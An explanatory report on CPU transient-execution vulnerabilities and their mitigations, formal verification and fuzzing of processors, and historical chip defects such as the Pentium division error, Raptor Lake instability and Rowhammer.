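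Cascade Lake had a hardware defence against the data-sampling attacks disclosed in May 2019, but by November researchers had bypassed it with a new version of one attack. TechPowerUp's *Intel CPUs Since Haswell Vulnerable to "Zombieload v2" Attacks, "Cascade Lake" Included* (2019) reports that they ran it on a Cascade Lake server chip and on the i9-9900K, a Coffee Lake Refresh chip. The new version used TSX, an Intel feature that groups instructions so that they either all take effect or all fail. Intel now lists microcode and software mitigations for it on Cascade Lake.

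Downfall followed in August 2023. It exploits an instruction that gathers values from scattered places in memory and can transiently pass on data left by another program. Cooper Lake, an Intel server chip from 2020, is unaffected by Meltdown, Foreshadow and all the data-sampling attacks of 2019, but it needs new microcode for Downfall, as does Cascade Lake. In the fleet above, a third of the servers in use in April 2025 would date from the first two years of replacement, when Cascade Lake was Intel's main server chip. The company would have retired its last servers affected by Meltdown that month but would still be running many affected by Downfall, a later fault in the same family.

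In July 2025, flaws that Microsoft researchers had found in AMD's Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors became public. The scheduler, which decides when each instruction may start, can treat a read as complete before its data has arrived. Instructions waiting for the read then start with a wrong value, and the effect on timing can reveal data from earlier writes or from the nearest cache. AMD's processors had been safe from Meltdown because they don't pass on forbidden data, but here they pass on invalid data for a different reason. AMD responded with microcode and a kernel patch.

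Randal judged in 2023 that Meltdown-type flaws had proven tractable, unlike Spectre. These attacks support her view in the narrow sense that processor makers could fix each one without giving up speculation. But each fix closes only one of the many routes by which a failing read can pass on data it should not. The makers did not find all the routes when they fixed the first, even though they knew by then what to look for.

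### New processors with an old flaw

Established chipmakers had to fix designs they had already been selling for years, but a newcomer could, in principle, avoid the flaw from the start. Chips based on RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company may use without a licence fee, are only now becoming fast enough for servers.

*Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026), by researchers at the CISPA security centre in Germany and KU Leuven in Belgium, tests all the commercially available RISC-V processors with out-of-order execution: the SiFive P550 and the Xuantie C910 and C920 from T-Head, Alibaba's chip company. All were vulnerable to a range of Spectre attacks. According to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips*, these attacks exploit the processors' guesses about branch directions, jump destinations, returns and the order of reads and writes. On the C910, the researchers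 read arbitrary kernel memory at 338 bytes a second, or about 12 seconds for a 4,096-byte page.

The designers of the three may not all have had years of warning. T-Head announced the C910 in July 2019, 18 months after the disclosure, so much of the design may predate the disclosure. SiFive has less of an excuse, because it announced the P550 in June 2021.

Ignorance explains little in either case, since RISC-V's governing body published a statement on Spectre and Meltdown in January 2018, cited in *ProcReverser* (2026), a study of processor flaws. A mistaken belief that RISC-V chips were too simple to be vulnerable explains more. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* reports that this belief was widely held and that nobody had shown a complete attack on a real RISC-V chip. The belief had some basis while most RISC-V chips ran instructions in order, but makers add speculation as soon as they want speed.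 Ronan Lashermes, a security engineer at the French institute Inria with experience of such designs, wrote on RISC-V's own website that the pursuit of peak performance brings hidden risks that people often underplay.

A new RISC-V chip that allows Spectre v1 is no worse on that count than the newest Intel chip, because neither has a hardware fix. Intel's customers are safer mainly because programmers have spent years adding protection to kernels, compilers and browsers for Intel's instruction set, and much of that work does not carry over to RISC-V. Phoronix's *Linux Lands Safeguard For RISC-V Against Another Microarchitectural Attack Vector* gives an example from Linux 6.19. A program asks for a kernel service by number, and the kernel checks that the number is in range before using it to look up an entry in a table. Spectre v1 bypasses this kind of check. Linux already protected the lookup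 on Intel, AMD and Arm chips but had left it unprotected on RISC-V.

On Spectre v2, the newer RISC-V chipmakers are behind Intel, which has sold chips with labelled branch predictions since 2019. Nothing forced them to catch up, because a chip with these leaks still counts as a correct RISC-V processor, and customers can compare speed far more easily than resistance to an attack that nobody has yet demonstrated.

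Loongson, a Chinese chipmaker with its own instruction set, had a related problem. SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* reports that its caches leaked disk-encryption keys and password hashes to ordinary programs. The company had fixed the leak in its 3A6000 model. Software cannot fix the older chips, so their owners have to replace them or turn off hyper-threading.

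RISC-V has no dedicated instruction to halt speculation. Programmers on other chips use such instructions to protect dangerous bounds checks. Ved Shanbhogue of the chip company Rivos has proposed adding these barriers to the instruction set, and his *Speculation Barriers* describes them as a way for developers to set the limits of speculation themselves. Until chips with the new instructions are on sale, programmers have to use ordinary instructions that happen to stop speculation on a particular processor. The CISPA and Leuven researchers had to identify these by experiment.

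## Formal proofs and automated search

Chip makers and programmers have mostly fixed transient leaks one at a time, after somebody demonstrated an attack. Researchers have also tried to deal with the whole class at once. Some prove mathematically that a program cannot leak in certain ways, and others build tools that search processors for undiscovered leaks.

### Languages cannot keep secrets within one process

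Browsers and companies like Cloudflare have relied on a programming language's own checks to protect data within a shared process. Mcilroy and colleagues concluded in 2019 that this protection fails on processors that use speculative execution. They argued partly from mathematics and partly by generalising from attacks they built.

Like Reineke's definition of correctness, the mathematical part separates the official state that a program can see from the chip's hidden state, such as the contents of the cache. A program can store a bit by choosing between two hidden states, then erase every trace of it from the official state. It can recover the bit if a later operation takes longer in one hidden state than in the other, and caches and predictors are designed to create such differences.

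To recover the bit, the program needs a clock, which the model defines as any counter that never runs backwards and whose reading *C*(*n*) after *n* steps stays within a fixed error *B* of a steady rate *r*:

|*C*(*n*) − *rn*| ≤ *B*

Suppose the operation takes δ more steps in the slow state and the program repeats it *k* times. The two clock readings then differ by at least *rk*δ − 2*B*, which is positive when *k* exceeds 2*B*/(*r*δ). This generalizes the argument about coarse browser clocks.

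This result does not cover an optimisation that switches itself off after a while. Such an optimisation would save only a fixed amount of time however long the program ran, so designers have little reason to build one. Mcilroy and colleagues therefore argue, without claiming a strict proof, that attackers can detect nearly all optimisations in this way.

To exploit a side channel, an attacker must be able to reach the secret. The V8 team built "universal read gadgets" for JavaScript and WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers also run. Each gadget follows all the language's rules but can read any chosen bit of the process's memory. The team built them using bounds checks, objects with different layouts and functions that accept varying numbers of arguments. Most languages have such features, so the researchers expected the same result for most languages on most processors of the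 time. This generalisation is well supported, but it is not a theorem. It also assumes that the attacker's code has a clock and shares an address space with the secret. Site isolation removes the shared address space, and the team did not study attacks between processes.

The same paper includes a proof that one software defence against Spectre v1 is correct. The proof holds for a model in which the processor guesses only at branches, so it doesn't cover Speculative Store Bypass.

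### A definition of a speculative leak

To prove that code is safe, researchers first need to define a leak. Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics*, use a property called speculative non-interference, which means that wrong guesses reveal nothing that correct execution would not. They assume an observer who sees the address of every memory access and the destination of every jump, but not the data. For any two starting states *s* and *t* of a program, the property requires:

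if correct(*s*) = correct(*t*), then speculative(*s*) = speculative(*t*)

Here "correct" stands for everything the observer sees when the processor never guesses, and "speculative" for everything the observer sees when it does.

The Spectre v1 example fails this test. Let `array1` have 16 entries and let `x` be 1,000. In state *s* the byte at that position is 83, and in state *t* it is 84. In correct execution the bounds check fails and neither array is read, so the observer sees the same thing in both cases. After a wrong guess, the processor reads `array2` at position 83 × 256 = 21,248 in state *s* and 84 × 256 = 21,504 in state *t*, so the observer can tell the two states apart.

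Fabian and colleagues built Spectector, a tool that checks the property for all starting values at once by calculating with symbols instead of particular numbers. It assumes the processor mispredicts every branch. This worst case covers a large class of real predictors, whose details manufacturers often keep secret.

Spectector can also confirm a repair. The Clang compiler offers speculative load hardening, which uses the actual result of the bounds check much as V8's poison register does. After a failed check, a mask turns 21,248 and 21,504 into the same all-ones value. The observer sees the same address whatever the secret is, and Spectector proves the repaired code safe from branch mispredictions.

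A program can leak a secret when a processor makes two kinds of wrong guess together, even if neither would leak it alone. In one example from Fabian and colleagues, a program replaces the address of a secret with the address of public data and then reaches a branch. The secret leaks only if the processor mispredicts the branch and also reads the old address before the replacement takes effect. Spectector can therefore combine its models of different guesses. But someone has to write each model, and Fabian and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still don't understand precisely how current processors speculate.

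A safety check in the Linux kernel has already failed because its model was incomplete. Before the kernel accepts an eBPF program, it checks that each memory access is safe on every path the program could take. Kirzner and Morrison (2021), in *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, found that the check covered only the paths of correct execution. They wrote a program with two blocks of code that could never both run in a correct execution. One block put a number of the attacker's choice into a register, and the other used that register as an address. The processor mispredicted and ran both, which let an ordinary user read kernel memory at 6.7 kilobytes a second with 99% accuracy.

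This is a form of Spectre v1 with no bounds check to bypass, so repairs that target dangerous bounds checks miss it. Kirzner and Morrison also found that compilers can create such code by accident. They identified dozens of places in Linux that were safe only by luck, for example because the attacker controlled only 32 bits of a 64-bit address. Speculative load hardening throughout the kernel would block all of these, but with an overhead of up to 2.7 times on kernel operations.

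### Contracts between hardware and software

Proofs about software would be more reliable if chipmakers told programmers what their chips may leak. A hardware-software contract states this formally by listing the values that may affect what an attacker can measure. The chip satisfies the contract if any two runs that agree on all the listed values also look the same to the attacker. Programmers then have to keep secrets out of those values.

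The choice of contract determines who has to repair Spectre v1. If the contract allows leaks only from instructions that officially run, the code in the example is safe as written and the processor maker has to prevent the leak. If it also allows leaks after mispredicted branches, the programmer has to add a mask. Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) point out in *dfence* that Intel and AMD already publish lists of instructions whose timing does not depend on their data. A full contract would also cover everything the processor does transiently.

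### Hiding traces or withholding secrets

Hardware designers can satisfy the stricter contract in two ways. One is to hide the changes speculation makes to the cache. SafeSpec, the 2018 design by Khasawneh and colleagues, keeps speculatively fetched lines in temporary storage and moves them into the cache only if the guess was right. An attacker who later times the 256 locations finds nothing. But transient instructions still compete with other instructions for the processor's arithmetic units and memory paths. A secret can therefore change how long an earlier, official instruction takes, and speculative interference attacks exploit this.

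The other way is to let the processor read a secret speculatively but block any instruction that would expose it. The chip has to track every value calculated from the secret until it has checked whether the guess was right. This protects against more than cache leaks, provided the designers have identified every kind of instruction that can expose a value. Davoli and colleagues say that such designs often need extensive hardware changes, which has hindered their adoption.

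Their own proposal needs less hardware because the programmer marks which values to protect. It adds an instruction, `dfence`, that withholds one register from later instructions until the processor has resolved the guesses on which its value depends:

```
if (x < array1_size) {
    v = array1[x];
    dfence v;
    y = array2[v * 256];
}
```

The processor can continue with other work, but it cannot use `v` as part of an address until the bounds check has finished. The same instruction stops Speculative Store Bypass, which software cannot detect on its own.

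An automatic checker detects any `dfence` that programmers have forgotten. It gives each register one label for correct execution and another for speculation. After the read from `array1`, `v` is public in correct execution but possibly secret in speculation, so the checker rejects any use of `v` in an address until a `dfence` makes both labels public.

On a prototype RISC-V processor, the instruction slowed cryptographic programs by less than 1% on average. In the same tests, disabling Speculative Store Bypass slowed them by up to 56%, and masking alone by up to 9%. These programs are small and their programmers label the secrets, so the result may not carry over to a kernel or a browser. The proof assumes that other defences protect the predictors for jump destinations and returns. It does not cover leaks through power use or through hardware that fetches data by treating values in memory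 as addresses.

Chip makers would have to add `dfence` to new processors. *Janus* (Ouyang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pointer authentication, which some Arm chips already have. Pointer authentication attaches a cryptographic signature to an address and checks it before use. The Janus compiler makes this check depend on the actual outcome of a branch, so if the processor mispredicts the branch, the signature doesn't match and the processor abandons the transient instructions. This slowed the SPEC CPU2017 benchmark programs by 3.85% on average and real applications by 2.97 to 7.80%.

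Janus does not cover wrong guesses about data, such as Speculative Store Bypass. It also relies on a failed signature check stopping speculation early enough, which Ouyang and colleagues confirmed by experiment on one Arm computer. The retpoline similarly relied on observed behaviour, and Retbleed defeated it on some Intel and AMD processors.

The third proposal deals with Spectre v2 in software and makes no assumptions about the branch predictor. In *Defeating Transient Execution Attacks by Limiting Secret Reachability*, Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues noticed that earlier attacks all depended on values the kernel had left in its registers. A gadget is of little use if the register that should contain the secret's address is empty. Their method, Register Hiding, empties the registers before each indirect jump, call or return and restores them at the destination. A companion method, ShadowCFI,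 stops an attacker from steering the processor to the wrong function's restoring code. The restoring code compares the current address with the intended one and keeps the registers empty if they differ.

Trujillo and colleagues assume that the attacker can send the processor to any byte of the kernel, even into the middle of an instruction. They scanned their modified Linux kernel to check that no such jump would restore the registers. On AMD's Zen 4, their defence, Register Hiding, reduced the total overhead of defences from 114.1% to 75.9% on LEBench, a kernel benchmark, and from 33.4% to 25.8% on server programs. The overhead of the current defences is high partly because one of them, saferet, makes the processor mispredict every return. Register Hiding still adds a lot of overhead to programs that constantly call the kernel, and it does not address Spectre v1.

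### Predicting attacks from a classification

A proof depends on a list of the ways a processor can speculate, and a good classification can show what is missing from that list. Canella and colleagues discovered six attacks in 2018 through this kind of reasoning.

Canella and colleagues identified three predictors that learn from past behaviour, which predict branch directions, jump destinations and returns. An attacker can train each one from inside the victim's process or from another process, using either the victim's own branch or a different branch that shares its predictor entry. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Published attacks already covered eight, and the team showed that the remaining four worked too.

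"A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses" sorted Meltdown-type attacks by the fault that triggers them, then tested faults that nobody had tried. Some leaked nothing, but two leaked data. One involved array bounds and the other involved memory protection keys, which Cloudflare later adopted to separate its customers.

The classification predicted new combinations of known causes. It was less useful for the data-sampling attacks of May 2019 because it sorted faults by type and not by the internal buffer a failing read might take its data from.

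### Random tests and what they recognise

Fuzzing, or running huge numbers of randomly generated tests, requires a way to recognise a fault but not a classification. Tavis Ormandy of Google used it to find Zenbleed, a flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors that became public in 2023. He ran each random program normally and then again with extra instructions that prevented the processor from working ahead. The final register values should have matched, but on Zen 2 they sometimes differed because recovery from a wrong guess could leave another program's data in part of a register.

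Ormandy's comparison worked because Zenbleed puts wrong values in the processor's registers. The same comparison would not find Spectre, which leaves every register correct. Revizor instead tests the chip against a contract. It generates a short program and looks for two inputs that should be indistinguishable under the contract. It then runs the program on the real chip with each input and measures the traces left in the cache. Under a contract that allows no speculative leaks, the bytes 83 and 84 from the earlier example should leave identical traces, so any consistent difference is a violation.

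Oleksenko, Guarnieri and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Hide and Seek with Spectres* that early contract testing was too slow to discover new kinds of leak. They looked for the causes and developed faster methods. Microsoft researchers later extended Revizor to test the boundaries between programs, the kernel and virtual machines, which led them to the flaws in AMD's scheduler that became public in July 2025. They also used it to check repairs, and found that a dedicated flush command stopped Foreshadow but an ordinary instruction for emptying the caches did not stop it by itself.

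Revizor needs a contract and a software model of the instructions it tests, but *TREVEX* (2026) describes a tool that needs neither. It looks for data that moves transiently from one security context to another when it should not, such as from the kernel to an ordinary program. The researchers tested 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and the Chinese company Zhaoxin, and found that the floating-point divider in some AMD chips could leak data from earlier calculations. They report that an ordinary program, or even a malicious website, could exploit this.

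In its April security bulletin, AMD (2026) lists products from its first two Zen generations as affected and says an operating system can stop the leak by setting one control bit. AMD had sold such chips since 2017, almost nine years before the flaw became public. It rates the flaw's severity at only 2.0 out of 10, because privileged code seldom uses floating-point arithmetic and the leaked data is limited. That is a good argument about the kernel, but it is less reassuring for ordinary programs, which use floating-point arithmetic routinely.

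TREVEX also found a new way to make AMD chips calculate transiently with a wrong floating-point value. The researchers first reported it as a separate flaw because, unlike an earlier attack, it did not need unusually small numbers. In a second notice, AMD (2026) places it under a vulnerability number from 2021 and considers the existing advice sufficient. A count of flaws therefore depends partly on how broadly the manufacturer described the earlier ones.

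Tools can also look for leaks before a chip is made, while engineers can still change the design. Many of these tools start from templates of known attacks, and *Phantom Trails*, by de Faveri Tron, Isemann and colleagues, warns that this makes them likely to find more attacks of the same kind. The paper presents a tool that works without templates. It reports that the tool found every known Spectre and Meltdown variant on BOOM, an open-source RISC-V design, within 24 hours, along with a new variant specific to that design. Outsiders can't repeat this for Intel or AMD chips because they don't have the design files. *Fuzzilicon*, by Lenzen, Rostami and colleagues, partly overcomes this limit by observing the microcode of finished x86 processors during tests.

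Better searches of software can also weaken existing defences, as happened with the first fix for Branch History Injection. AMD's *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* (2026) responds to a researcher who chained several gadgets together and built a tool, SymSpec, to find them. AMD sees no new vulnerability and says its advice on Spectre v1 still applies, though that advice protects only software whose programmers have followed it.

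AI systems have found old bugs in software, but they found none of these processor flaws. Some hardware researchers propose using large language models to write tests that draw on expert knowledge. This could help a search reach unusual parts of a processor, but the tool would still need a way to recognise a leak. For example, a tool that measures only the cache will miss a secret that leaks through the timing of the divider.

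## Case reports and counts of other chip defects

Processor defects can make chips give wrong answers, freeze, or wear out years early, and most don't involve speculative execution or leaked secrets. Knowing how long these defects went unnoticed helps to show whether the two decades it took to discover Spectre were unusual.

### The Pentium division error

Intel released the Pentium in March 1993 with a faster method of division. The hard part of long division is choosing each digit of the quotient, and the Pentium looked up each digit in a table. It worked in base four, so it produced two binary digits at a time, where the older 486 produced one. Each base-four digit could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The negative digits let the chip correct for an earlier digit that was slightly too large. In base ten, for example, a first digit of 3 followed by −1 gives 30 − 1 = 29.

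The table had 2,048 entries, and the processor looked up each one using seven bits of the remainder and four bits of the divisor. Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. Later digits can't make up for a wrong 0, because together they can add at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3 of a unit in the current place, and the correct digit is 2 only where the quotient still needs more than that.

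The best-known example is 4,195,835 / 3,145,727. The correct answer is about 1.33382, but a flawed Pentium gave 1.33374. Multiplying the answer by the divisor should give back 4,195,835, but *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (Gwennap, Microprocessor Report, December 1994) gives the flawed chip's result as 4,195,579, which is 256 too low. The divisor is one less than 3 × 2²⁰. In binary, its digits are 1.0111 followed by a long run of ones, which is one of five patterns that can lead to a missing entry. Whether this happens also depends on the number being divided.

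About one in 9 billion random pairs of numbers triggered the Pentium's division error, so a test with a million random divisions would have had about a 0.01% chance of finding it. Intel's testers found it in May or June 1994, and the company corrected the design but told no customers. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematician studying prime numbers, noticed that three Pentiums gave the same wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441 while his older computers got it right. Intel's technical support dismissed his report, so he emailed magazines and colleagues, and the trade press had reported the error by 7 November.

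Sources disagree on how the entries went missing. *The Pentium Problem* quotes Intel's explanation that a script for loading the table into the chip left out a few entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) rejects this explanation, based on a table reconstructed from the transistors of a faulty chip. The table lacked 16 entries, 11 of them harmless, along the line where the wrong mathematical boundary would have ended it. A copying error is unlikely to produce that pattern. Intel may have used "script" to mean the program that calculated the table, in which case its statement was true but misleading. Robert Colwell, an architect of the Pentium Pro, blamed a faulty proof that engineers had used to shrink a table inherited from the 486. That account is doubtful because the 486 had no such table.

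Intel repaired the defect by putting 2 in every unused entry. This removed the gaps and simplified the circuit, cutting the rows it needed from 112 to 74.

### Once in 27,000 years or every 24 days

Intel told customers that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter the error once every 27,000 years. IBM Research (1994) calculated that it could happen once every 24 days, and IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December.

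| Estimate | Chance of error per division | Divisions per day | Time between errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 1 in 9 billion | 1,000 | 27,000 years |
| IBM | 1 in 100 million | 4.2 million | 24 days |

Intel's assumptions actually give 9 million days, or about 25,000 years, but this discrepancy is tiny compared with the gap between the two companies' estimates. IBM assumed a chance of error per division 90 times as high as Intel's and 4,200 times as many divisions, so its estimated error rate was 378,000 times as high. The companies disagreed far more about how many divisions people do than about how often a division fails.

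IBM had good reason to argue that failures were more likely than Intel estimated. Intel assumed that all bit patterns were equally likely, but ordinary arithmetic often produces the ones that can trigger the error. For example, a computer that subtracts 1.1 from 4.1 stores a number slightly different from 3, and a divisor just below 3 can trigger the error. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, called such numbers "bruised integers". According to Stanford News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, he found that they could raise the error rate from one in 40 billion to one in a million, and that the rate reached one in a few thousand in the most vulnerable programs.

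IBM's count of divisions is much harder to defend. It assumed that a user's spreadsheet calculates for 15 minutes a day, doing about 5,000 divisions a second. Gwennap objected that most spreadsheets finish in a fraction of a second and that recalculating them mostly repeats the same divisions, which cannot produce new errors. More than 80% of the errors would also fall beyond the sixth digit, where few users would notice them. IBM sold a competing processor, the PowerPC, and Gwennap considered its ban a marketing ploy.

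Reports from actual use support Intel's position. *Intel's $475 million error* names Nicely as apparently the only person who noticed the fault in practice, although the game designer John Romero recalled in a 2019 talk that a colleague had encountered it while programming *Quake*. But Intel had offered new chips only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division, and anyone could reproduce the error in a spreadsheet. A week after IBM's announcement, Intel gave in and agreed to replace every flawed Pentium on request, and took a charge of $475 million. Gwennap had expected the earlier, restricted programme to cost less than $10 million.

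Intel could not fix the Pentium with a microcode update because the chip's microcode was permanently set during manufacture. The Pentium Pro of 1995 had room for a patch of up to 60 microcode instructions, which Intel had added for its own testing. After the recall, Intel realised that it could also use such patches to fix chips it had already sold.

### Freezes, withdrawn features and worn-out clocks

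In 1997 Pentium owners learned that any program could freeze their computer with one invalid instruction, whose code begins with the bytes F0 0F. On a shared server, one user could stop everyone's work until somebody restarted the machine. Chips with this fault, known as the F00F bug, had been on sale for about four years. Operating-system makers found a way to prevent the freeze, and Intel corrected the fault in later chips.

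AMD's Phenom went on sale in November 2007 with a fault in how it cached address translations. In rare circumstances, an outdated copy of a page-table entry could replace the current one, which could crash the computer or corrupt data. AMD disclosed the problem within weeks. Motherboard makers distributed a workaround that slowed the chip noticeably, and AMD began selling a corrected version in the spring of 2008.

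Intel introduced its transactional memory feature, TSX, with the Haswell processors of June 2013. A developer outside the company reportedly found a fault in it that could make programs behave unpredictably, and in August 2014 Intel turned the feature off with a microcode update. The update protected customers' data but removed a feature that some of them had bought the chip to use.

The Atom C2000, a small Intel processor for network equipment and storage devices, had a fault that appeared only as the chip aged. One of its clock outputs could fail, and the device would then stop working and not restart. Intel introduced the chip in September 2013 and acknowledged the fault in January 2017. Cisco warned its customers that failures could begin after about 18 months of use. Equipment makers could add a workaround to the circuit board, but software could not restore a clock that had failed.

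Sinkclose, a flaw in AMD processors going back to 2006 or perhaps earlier, lasted far longer than any of these. Enrique Nissim and Krzysztof Okupski of the security company IOActive described it in August 2024. A compatibility feature let software redirect some of the memory accesses made in System Management Mode, a processor mode with even more privileges than the kernel. An attacker who already controlled the kernel could use the feature to run malicious code in this mode, where it can survive a reinstallation of the operating system. AMD issued firmware updates for many of its chips, though not for the oldest.

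Like Spectre, Sinkclose exploited a feature that worked as its maker had designed it.

### Raptor Lake: two years of crashes

Intel began selling its 13th-generation desktop processors, code-named Raptor Lake, in October 2022. The 14th generation followed a year later with much the same design. Some owners found that games and other programs kept crashing. Notebookcheck reports that Korean players of the fighting game *Tekken 8* first brought the problem to wide attention in early 2024.

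Many games stopped with messages about a lack of video memory, which led owners to blame their graphics cards rather than the processor. In a comment below Intel's later account of the fault, one owner described a computer built in 2023 that crashed once or twice a week, although its processor and memory passed stress tests. The owner reinstalled the operating system, bought a new drive and damaged the motherboard while taking parts out, and suspected the processor only after reading that many others had the same trouble. Nobody has verified the story, but it shows why a fault of this kind is hard to diagnose from one machine.

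Intel's explanation changed several times during 2024. In the spring, attention focused on motherboards that supplied more power than Intel recommended, and Intel responded in May with safer default settings. In June it issued microcode 0x125 to correct an algorithm that let some chips run too fast when hot. Neither turned out to be the main cause. After examining returned chips, Intel reported that faulty microcode was producing voltage requests that were too high, and it released microcode 0x129 in August as a partial fix.

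Hannaford, an Intel employee, gave the fullest account in September, in *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*. The damage occurs in the clock tree, the circuit that distributes the timing signal within a core. High voltage and heat age this circuit and distort the signal, so the core needs more voltage to work reliably. Programs begin to fail once the core needs more than it receives. Hannaford lists four conditions that can cause the damage: excessive power from the motherboard, the algorithm corrected in June, the voltage requests corrected in August, and further excessive requests while the computer is idle or lightly loaded. Microcode 0x12B corrected the last of these and included the June and August corrections.

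heise online's *Intel Raptor Lake* describes the clock circuit as too weakly dimensioned for its task. The fault therefore combined a vulnerable design with instructions that wore it out. Intel's ability to change microcode after sale limited the damage, but microcode had also caused much of it.

An update cannot reverse the ageing. Hannaford described the degradation as irreversible in an interview summarised by TechPowerUp, which advises owners of unstable chips to have them replaced. Intel extended its warranty by two years, including for chips bought before the announcement. The extension helps only owners who recognise the symptoms, which are easy to mistake for a software problem.

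Intel released another update, microcode 0x12F, in 2025, more than seven months after the September one, according to OC3D's *Intel issues new fix for 13th/14th gen Raptor Lake instability issue*. The company prepared it after a limited number of reports about computers that had run for several days under light load. It said its diagnosis of the cause had not changed and that the update had no measurable effect on speed. Heise online thought it impossible to judge whether the update had resolved the problem.

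Owners have continued to post complaints below Hannaford's account. One of the most detailed concerns a 24-core chip running microcode 0x133. Intel's diagnostic tool passed the chip, but a program that tested one core at a time found a calculation error on one core within 11 seconds and repeatedly crashed on another. The owner's computer stopped crashing after he disabled a group of four cores that included both. He thinks Intel's tool missed the faults because it tests all the cores together, which is plausible but unproven. Such complaints can't show how common the failures are, because owners whose computers work have no reason to write. They also can't show whether the newer microcode has failed or the chips had already aged.

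Intel also had a separate manufacturing problem with this generation, oxidation in the connections between a chip's layers. XMG, a laptop maker, cites Intel's statement that better manufacturing and checks had resolved this by early 2023 and that few affected chips had reached customers. The two problems are easy to confuse. In one comment, a school's computer manager blamed all the crashes on impure copper, which would mean microcode couldn't help, but Intel's analysis of returned chips points to voltage.

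### Rowhammer

Rowhammer is a fault in main memory that lets an attacker change data without permission. The memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row, typically every 64 milliseconds. Reading one row many times in quick succession makes the cells in neighboring rows leak faster. If a cell loses too much charge before the next refresh, its bit changes.

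In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel published the first large public study of memory errors caused by reading the same rows repeatedly. They tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers and found errors in 110, or 85%. The oldest vulnerable module dated from 2010, and every module they tested from 2012 and 2013 had errors. In the worst cases, 139,000 reads caused an error. At roughly 50 nanoseconds each, those reads take about 7 milliseconds, well within one refresh interval.

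The trend with age suggests a physical cause. As manufacturers packed memory cells closer together, each cell held less charge and its neighbours disturbed it more. In 2015 Google researchers used flipped bits to alter page tables, which gave an ordinary program access to memory it should not have had and let it take control of the computer.

Manufacturers responded by adding circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh the neighbouring rows early, but newer memory still fails. In 2021 researchers at ETH Zurich produced errors on all 40 DDR4 memory modules they tested, using irregular patterns of reads that the circuits missed. In September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google reported errors on all 15 modules they tested of DDR5, the next generation, though all 15 came from one manufacturer, SK Hynix.

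Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair small errors, does not fully solve the problem either. Also in 2025, researchers changed bits on servers with DDR4 memory while all error correction was active. They altered a public key, the number a server uses to check digital signatures, and the server then accepted signatures from someone without the real key.

Rowhammer is a latent failure class by the definition used here, but it stayed hidden for only about four years, from the oldest failing module to the 2014 study. Its persistence after discovery is more remarkable. Twelve years later, manufacturers still cannot add space between the cells without giving up capacity that customers want, much as processor makers cannot give up speculation.

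### What the errata lists contain

Famous cases are a tiny fraction of known defects. In 1995, Intel's list of errata for the Pentium had 21 entries, including the division error. Sarangi, Narayanasamy and colleagues (2007) wrote that almost every modern processor has tens or even hundreds of design errors that its maker discovers after shipping.

*RemembERR* is a database of errata that Intel and AMD published between 2008 and 2022, covering 12 generations of Intel Core processors and AMD's processor families. Its creators collected 2,563 entries and merged those that described the same fault, using a program to compare titles and checking the results by hand. Two researchers then classified each fault independently and discussed their disagreements.

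| Maker | Entries | Distinct errata | Entries per erratum | Share without a suggested workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 2,057 | 743 | 2.8 | 35.9% |
| AMD | 506 | 385 | 1.3 | 28.1% |
| Both | 2,563 | 1,128 | 2.3 | about 33% |

Some faults survived through 11 generations. The table does not show how many passed from one generation to the next, because the removed duplicates include repeats within documents as well as across them. Intel's higher ratio may also reflect how Intel divides its lists, so the ratio is poor evidence that Intel's chips inherit more faults than AMD's.

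A maker that has published an erratum may still leave it in the next design because fixing it would cost more than the fault does. Other errata resemble Spectre in that they were already in several generations when someone first noticed them. A count of repeated entries cannot separate these from faults that the maker knew about and kept.

The database better explains why tests miss faults. Almost half of the errata, 49%, require at least two different kinds of trigger, such as a change of power state together with a particular configuration setting. If a processor had 100 possible triggers, testing each one alone would take 100 tests, but testing every pair would take 4,950 and every set of three 161,700. Changes in power state are among the most common triggers, and over two-thirds of the errata occur in virtual machines or need System Management Mode, conditions that many test programs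 seldom cover.

*ISAAC* (2025), a paper on testing processor designs, gives two typical examples. Some 12th-generation Intel chips can save the wrong address for the data of a floating-point instruction. AMD's Zen 3 can fail to stop for a debugging program when a write crosses the boundary between two 4,096-byte blocks with certain timing. Both faults escaped extensive testing before sale, and few users will ever encounter either one. Engineers commonly measure how much of a design their tests exercise, but even a score near 100% does not mean they have tried every combination of events.

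### Processors that silently miscalculate

Errata describe faults in a design, which every chip of that design shares. A single chip can also have a manufacturing defect that makes it occasionally calculate wrongly without reporting an error. Engineers call the result silent data corruption. Like the Pentium error, it gives no warning, but another chip of the same model will usually give the right answer.

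Engineers long assumed that such errors came mainly from cosmic rays and other random disturbances. Facebook, now Meta, began to investigate unexplained errors in 2018. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that the company had found hundreds of faulty processors and that many errors were repeatable, which random radiation cannot explain. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a machine that sometimes calculated a file's size as zero, which caused a database to lose files. Google published an account of its own faulty cores in 2021 and called them "mercurial".

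| Company | Sample | Method | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Size of fleet not disclosed | Investigation of wrong results in production | A few cores per several thousand machines |
| Meta | Hundreds of thousands of machines | Tests during maintenance and alongside normal work | About 1 device in 1,000 |
| Alibaba | More than 1 million processors | 633 test programs over 32 months | 3.61 processors in 10,000 |

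*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) compares Meta's rate of one device in a thousand with the one in a million that earlier studies had assumed for random disturbances. The two rates describe errors with different causes, and the earlier studies had left out the much more common one.

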